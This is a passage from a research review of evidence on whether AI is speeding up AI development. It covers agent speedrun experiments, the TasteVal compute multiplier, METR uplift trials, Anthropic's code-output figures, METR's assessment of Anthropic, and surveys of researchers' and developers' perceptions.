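Even the middle estimates are small compared with the roughly $250,000 of labour that people had put into the contest. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth only about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and half of GPT-5.5's, and called the agents' work "mostly fiddling with knobs".

The comparison may be unfair to agents, because 70% to 90% of the money went on experiments, many of them probably wasteful. But METR thinks cheaper experiments would be unlikely to raise the maximum gain. The comparison may also be unfair because the starting program already contained some improvements by other agents. On the other hand, models that remember solutions from their training data could bias the results in the agents' favor. In separate runs that started from a much older record, METR found signs that the models' training data had included later solutions.

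Agents also misjudge their own results, because a lucky run can look like an improvement. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) analyzes 310 experiments from eight agent runs on the speedrun. Only 16% of the results that the agents took for improvements truly beat the best so far, but later experiments built on 91% of these supposed improvements. A developer who relied on such an agent would have to spend some of the saved time checking its work.

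### Choosing experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures the skill of deciding which experiments are worth running separately from the skill of coding them. Its eight tasks include selecting training text and fine-tuning an existing model. The person or model being tested only describes experiments and interprets the results, while the same AI coding agent runs the experiments for everyone. Each attempt has 40 hours on one H100 chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, who designed their experiments without AI help, and used the best human attempt on each task as the standard.

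The compute multiplier measures a model's skill relative to an expert's. A model that takes 20 hours of chip time to reach a score that took the expert 40 has a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). It cost about $280 per attempt, compared with $9,100 for an expert. The multiplier of the best models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every three months afterwards (interval 1.7 to 5 months).

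But Jaffe and Sherburn found that the quality of the models' final solutions rose at a steady rate, doubling every 14.6 months. They measured quality on a scale where a simple starting solution scores 0 and the expert's scores 1.

The two trends can differ because the last hours of an attempt usually add little. Suppose an expert makes 90% of the gain in the first 5 hours and the remaining 10% in the next 35. A model that takes 40 hours to reach 90% of that gain has a multiplier of 5/40, or 0.125. A model that takes 40 hours to equal the expert's final score has a multiplier of 1. The second model's gain is only a ninth larger, but its multiplier is eight times as high. The multiplier matters to a laboratory that is short of chips, but users of the finished system will notice only its quality.

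Jaffe and Sherburn kept the tasks private, so the models are unlikely to have seen the answers. The main weakness is that the tasks can be scored quickly and reliably, unlike much real research. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, but with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant.

An AI model also classified 540 of the models' solutions by originality and found no component new to the literature in any of them, or in the experts' solutions. Most solutions combined known techniques, which may be enough to build a good model for a narrow task.

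### People working with AI

Many developers use AI as an assistant, and tests of agents working alone don't measure how much time AI saves these developers. The best way to measure this is to randomly assign people to work with or without AI. In a METR trial using tools from early 2025, AI slowed experienced developers by about 20%. METR (2026) began a larger trial in August 2025 but reported in February 2026 that its results were unreliable, because a growing number of developers had declined to take part rather than work without AI. If these developers benefit most from AI, a trial without them will underestimate the benefit.

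In the pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of working time to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model. METR randomly assigned each of them Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the other group achieved in eight, so they worked 1.8 times as fast. This is direct evidence that a newer model can shorten a development task, but it comes from one small program and does not show how much either model helps compared with no AI.

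### Speedrun records credited to agents

Agents have also contributed to speedrun records outside controlled tests. METR found that, of the 77 records up to March 2026, the contest credited four jointly to an AI agent and a human. All four were among the last 46 records, so agents had a part in about 9% of those. According to *Aster* (2026), which describes one of the agents, three of the four records cut the time by 0.9%, 1.3% and 1.6%. These gains were ordinary, as the average record after January 2025 cut the time by 1.3%.

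METR rated the depth of each idea on a four-step scale. Changing a setting is a shallow idea, for example, while a breakthrough is original research that others widely adopt, such as the Muon training method. The agents' ideas were all shallow or moderate. One agent did find that the program had been ignoring one of its settings for months, which people had missed.

A random selection of recent human records would look much the same, so four cases can't show that agents have shallower ideas than people. People outside the teams also don't know how much guidance the agents had, how much their runs cost or how many attempts failed. The records show that agents can make real improvements, but not that they have sped up progress in the contest overall.

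### Eight times as much code

AI companies' internal figures suggest a much larger effect. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much finished code per day into the company's shared code in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It cautioned that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

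Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argued that the figure still implies that researchers get more than twice as much done. Kwa's simplest model treats research as a product of coding and other work, such as planning experiments and interpreting them:

research output = code^0.5 × other work^0.5

The exponent of 0.5 for code is based on the assumption that researchers used to spend half their time coding. If code increases eightfold and other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or 2.83. If they had spent only 30% of their time coding, the factor would be 8^0.3, or about 1.9.

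Extra code may be of little use while researchers wait for experiments or struggle for ideas. Kwa argues that researchers would then have moved time from coding to those other tasks, so code could have grown eightfold only if AI made coding more than 20 times as fast. The time saved would allow so much other work that total output would still rise by a factor close to 2.83.

The reply assumes that people divide their time sensibly and that new code is as useful as old code. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers wrote about 1.8 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI, though the estimate was very uncertain. Dividing the eightfold increase in code by 1.8 leaves an increase of about 4.4 times, and the gain in output falls to 2.1. Kwa quotes a colleague who suggested that AI code might be 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of it might have very little value. On those figures,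 the gain would be 1.6. Kwa's own central estimate is about 2.5. We can't tell which estimate is right from line counts alone.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR staff then spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 to examine the company's progress more directly, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews.

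The published estimate relies mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the ratio to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, which would exaggerate the company's acceleration, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. METR judged overall that the pace of progress had roughly doubled, but it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

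Mowshowitz points out that including models Anthropic had not released raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the graph and found that it also fits a one-off jump with the first Mythos model, followed by a pace 1.63 times the old one. If that is right, part of the apparent doubling won't continue.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, though other factors had probably helped at the start. But METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Outsiders can check the arithmetic on benchmark scores but have to rely on METR's judgement about the cause.

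Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, also report the caveat that the faster progress might apply only to well-specified tasks that a computer or a language model can grade. This matters less for task-specific systems, which usually have a defined job and a test of success. But the assessment measured general-purpose models at one company, not whether anyone was building narrow systems faster.

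Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, roughly guesses that researchers would have to work ten times as fast to double the pace of overall AI progress. Capability depends on training computation as well as software, so if computation keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the total. Improving software takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power for experiments doesn't grow any faster, software progress speeds up by only the square root of the speedup in labour, so researchers have to work four to nine times as fast. Cotra raises the guess to ten because faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner.

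Kwa's estimate of 2.5 would make software improve only about 1.6 times as fast under the same square-root rule. The two estimates don't directly contradict each other, because they cover different periods and Kwa counted only AI's help with coding. Both depend on simple formulas that nobody has tested well at this scale.

### From faster building to more systems in use

Even a tenfold speedup in building models might not bring many more task-specific systems into use, because collecting data, testing and approval also take time. Suppose an AI system that reads medical scans takes 20 months to reach hospitals, including five months for approval. These figures are invented, but five months is realistic given the FDA's median review time of 142 days.

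| Stage | Months now | Months if building is ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting and labelling data | 6 | 6 |
| Building and training the model | 4 | 0.4 |
| Testing in hospitals | 5 | 5 |
| Approval | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 20 | 16.4 |

The project becomes 1.22 times as fast. If *p* is the share of the original time that the faster stage took up, then

speedup of the whole project = 1 / (1 − *p* + *p*/10)

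Here *p* is 4/20, or 0.2. For a customer-service tool that needs no approval and spends 70% of its schedule on building, the same improvement would make the project 2.7 times as fast. Better building tools should therefore help most where data already exist and mistakes are easy to correct after launch.

Shorter projects don't necessarily mean more systems each year. If companies start ten scan readers every year, they will still finish about ten a year once all projects follow the shorter schedule. Saving 3.6 months on each project makes about three launches fall a year earlier, so the count might rise to 13 for one year and then return to ten.

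For a lasting increase, companies have to start more projects. Faster building could let them do so if building takes up most of their engineers' time, even if it is a small part of each project's total length. Suppose engineers spend 60% of their hours on building. Making building ten times faster would cut the work on each system to 46% of what it was, so the same staff could handle about 2.2 times as many projects. The companies would also need more data, more hospitals willing to run trials and more reviewers at the FDA.

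A company could instead spend the same four months building and run ten times as many experiments, which might produce a better scan reader. How much better depends on what limits its accuracy. If the hospital has scans from only a few dozen patients with the disease, scans from a few dozen more patients might help more than any number of extra experiments.

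## What developers and forecasters report

Surveys of AI developers about the pace of their field go back further than most of the experiments. The answers cover areas of AI that nobody has benchmarked well, but they depend on memory and guesswork.

### Careers in two halves

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, and its collaborators surveyed researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the 2016 results, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reported the 2022 and 2023 results. Respondents named the area of AI they had worked in longest and said whether progress there had been faster in the first or second half of their time in it.

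| Survey | People contacted | Respondents | Second half faster | First half faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1,634 | 352 (21%) | 67% | 10% |
| 2022 | about 4,271 | 738 (17%) | 56% | 18% |
| 2023 | 18,459 | 2,778 (15%) | 60% | 17% |

Most respondents in every round remembered progress speeding up. But steady percentage growth also brings larger absolute gains each year, so a researcher could reasonably call the second half faster even if the growth rate never changed.

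Respondents also compared different periods. They had spent a median of about five years in their area, so a typical respondent in 2023 compared roughly 2018–2021 with 2021–2023, while someone with a 20-year career compared 2003–2013 with 2013–2023. If progress sped up once, around 2012, and then held steady, the veteran would probably say the second half was faster, and the typical respondent would probably say the halves were about equal. For the same reason, the fall from 67% in 2016 to 60% in 2023 isn't evidence that acceleration weakened.

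Researchers may also remember recent advances better than old ones, and those whose area stagnated may have left it. Prominent researchers were less likely to reply in 2023, when those with more than 1,000 citations took part at 69% of the average rate. The answers suggest a widespread impression that the pace was rising across many areas of AI, but they can't be used to estimate how much it rose. They predate reasoning models, so they are not evidence about the more recent acceleration in benchmark scores.

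### Expected dates for single tasks

AI Impacts also asked when AI would be able to do particular tasks, most of them narrow, such as folding laundry or transcribing speech in a noisy room. In 2016, respondents expected AI to be able to do 20 of the 32 tasks within ten years.

One of the tasks was to write short, readable Python code for a simple algorithm, such as one that sorts a list. The 36 people who considered it gave a median estimate of 8.2 years, or about late summer 2024. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, could already do this easily. The task therefore took at most 6.8 years to achieve, at least a sixth less than expected. That could mean progress sped up, or just that the task was easier than researchers had thought.

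Between 2022 and 2023, the expected dates moved earlier for 21 of 32 tasks and later for 11. The average date moved one year earlier. Because a little over a year had passed between the surveys, the average expected wait shrank by about two years.

Respondents in the newer surveys, however, gave later dates than the 2016 respondents for 15 of 18 tasks and earlier dates for only 3. Some of this shift was unavoidable, because AI Impacts kept asking about old tasks whether or not AI had already done them, and people asked in 2022 could only name a future date. For example, the 2016 respondents expected AI to beat the best human players at the video game Angry Birds by 2019, so any 2022 answer had to be later.

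Differences in question wording make comparisons even harder. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, found that researchers surveyed in 2019 expected AI to perform many tasks sooner than those surveyed in 2016 did. But AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) warns that much of the 2019 data can't be compared directly with the other rounds because many questions were reworded.

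Even a real shift to an earlier date is not a forecast of acceleration. Suppose that in 2022 a researcher thinks AI is 40% of the way to doing a task and gains five percentage points a year. The remaining 60 points will take 12 years, until 2034. By 2023 the researcher might change that date for either of two reasons:

- A new model shows that AI is already 60% of the way there. At the old pace, the remaining 40 points take eight years, until 2031.
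- AI is 45% of the way there, as expected, but now seems to be gaining seven points a year. The remaining 55 points also take about eight years, until 2031.

The new date is the same, but only the second researcher expects faster progress.

The 2016 forecasts for narrow tasks were fairly accurate up to early 2023. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, calculated that the experts had expected AI to reach 9 milestones by then, and judged that it had reached 10. The corrected version of the essay gives the forecasts a Brier score of 0.21. This is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. Lengthening all the forecast timelines by a factor of 1.5 would have worsened the score to 0.26, and shortening them by the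 same factor would have worsened it to 0.29. AI therefore reached narrow-task milestones at about the pace that researchers had expected, though some of them may have expected acceleration.

### Forecasts of acceleration itself

One question in the surveys was about the argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. In 2016, 51% of respondents gave this argument at least an even chance of being broadly correct. The share was 54% in 2022 and, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 53% in 2023.

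Over the same period, the year by which respondents gave AI a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task moved from 2061 to 2060 and then to 2047. Researchers came to expect very capable AI much sooner, but they did not become more likely to believe in explosive feedback.

These dates also depend on how the question is worded. In 2023, people asked when the chance would reach 50% gave a wait of 17 years, while people asked for the chance by certain years gave answers that implied 34. That gap is larger than the 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, so the respondents' estimates can't have been very firm. Wording doesn't explain the shift, though, because both surveys used both versions of the question.

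More recent forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly questions AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting contests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a round from April and May 2026. Panelists predicted METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate, the length of task that a model completes four times out of five. It stood at 1.5 hours when the survey began. They forecast its level at the end of 2026 and the year it would reach eight hours, and together these answers imply a pace:

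| Group | Forecast for end of 2026 | Eight hours reached in | Implied doubling time to end of 2026 | Implied doubling time afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 | 7 months | 29 to 39 months |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 | 7 months | 10 to 20 months |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 | 8 months | 85 to 93 months |

The experts' first figure matches the 2019 to 2025 pace in METR's original data for tasks completed half the time. After 2026, all three groups' medians imply a slowdown. This inference is rough because the medians come from separate questions, and a panelist near the middle on one may not be near the middle on the other. Still, these answers don't suggest that the typical panelist expected acceleration.

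The near-term forecasts soon looked too low. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. It had doubled within three weeks of the survey's start, although a single release is weak evidence of the average pace over a year.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040. A single probability for one date can't show whether the experts expected progress to speed up.

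The panel's average forecast of AI's overall impact by 2040 also rose, from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-point scale, among experts who answered in both mid-2025 and spring 2026. The increase could mean that they expect faster progress, or that they now think existing abilities will matter more.

### How much faster developers feel

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, mostly software engineers, researchers, academics and founders, about how AI had affected their own work. The median respondent reported doing tasks three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of the change in the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how the question was worded.

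Gains in speed and gains in value differ because AI changes which tasks people choose. A researcher might use it to build an interactive chart in an hour instead of two days, but might never have bothered to make the chart without AI. Value is therefore a better measure of the pace of development than speed.

On one of the value questions, the median respondent recalled a gain of 1.3 times for March 2025, reported 2 times for March 2026 and predicted 2.5 times for March 2027. By these answers, the multiplier rose by 54% in the first year and would rise by 25% in the second. These workers expect AI to help them more each year, but they don't expect that growth to accelerate.

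The sample was far from random. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, while the response rate was much higher among METR's staff and their contacts. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about earlier evidence of overestimates. METR also examined seven people who claimed gains of at least tenfold on two or more of the value questions. Two of them had public work that METR could inspect, and METR was confident that both had overstated their gains.

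Anthropic's surveys of its employees have more strongly influenced how people judge AI research, because the company has used them as evidence about risk. In May 2026, METR reviewed a report in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found that the survey provided little evidence for it. METR said the sample was small, the survey was poorly framed and the answer options were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

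These flaws make a change of pace harder to detect. Anthropic's published surveys on Opus 4.5 and 4.6 each had fewer than 20 respondents, so one person's answer could move a percentage by more than five points. If the only options were "less than twice as fast" and "at least twice as fast", a rise from 1.2 to 1.9 times would not show up.

In a later Anthropic survey, from March 2026, employees reported a median fourfold gain in output. The following month, the company described AI's contribution as "well short of" a sustained doubling of its overall pace of progress. Both could be true, because progress also depends on computing power. Kwa cites a rough formula in which the pace is proportional to researchers' output to the power 0.55. With the same computing power, a fourfold gain in output would multiply the pace by 4^0.55, or about 2.1. That is still slightly more than a doubling, so either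 the employees overstated their gains or their output matters less than the formula assumes.

### Beliefs against the clock

The only study METR knows of that compared developers' beliefs with measured times for the same people is its own trial, which ran from February to June 2025. Sixteen experienced developers listed tasks from open-source projects they already worked on. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task, and the developers recorded how long each one took.

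Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% interval 2% to 39%), but the developers believed afterwards that AI had made them about 20% faster. A job that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it, and the developers thought it had taken about 80.

This result comes from experts using early-2025 tools on code they knew well, and many of them had little experience with AI. It doesn't show that AI slows developers now. METR's follow-up, which began in August 2025, covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten who had taken part in the first trial, AI shortened tasks by an estimated 18%, with an interval from 38% shorter to 9% longer. For the 47 newcomers, the estimate was 4% shorter, with an interval from 15% shorter to 9% longer.

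Both estimates are probably too low, because the trial missed many of the tasks where AI helps most. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had held back some tasks to avoid doing them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. For example, if AI shortens five of a developer's tasks from 5 hours to 4.5 each and a sixth from 20 hours to 2, it saves 46% of the total time. If the developer leaves out the sixth task, the measured saving is only 10%. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably also made people more selective.

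The follow-up also shows how self-reports can add to measured data. The recorded times did not reflect the missing tasks, and METR learned why those tasks were missing by asking the developers.

Developers also seem to have some idea where AI helps, even if they misjudge how much. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the follow-up using predictions developers made before METR assigned the tasks. AI saved an estimated 12% of the time on tasks they had expected it to shorten substantially, compared with 6% overall. Such predictions could help a company choose which parts of a project to give to AI.

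Self-reports are much weaker evidence of the size of a speedup than timed comparisons, and can replace them only where none exist. They can still reveal a trend if the same people answer the same question repeatedly and their bias stays constant. For example, if everyone overstates the speedup by half, a true rise from 1.2 to 1.6 times will appear as a rise from 1.8 to 2.4 times, which is still an increase of a third.

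METR's 2026 survey doesn't meet that condition, because respondents recalled the figure for March 2025 a year later. Their median of 1.3 times is close to the gain that developers in the 2025 trial believed they were getting from AI while it was slowing them down. METR wants to survey the same people again and recommends also asking managers, who may judge the value of their teams' work more accurately. A repeat in March 2027 could compare the forecast of 2.5 times only with what respondents believe by then.
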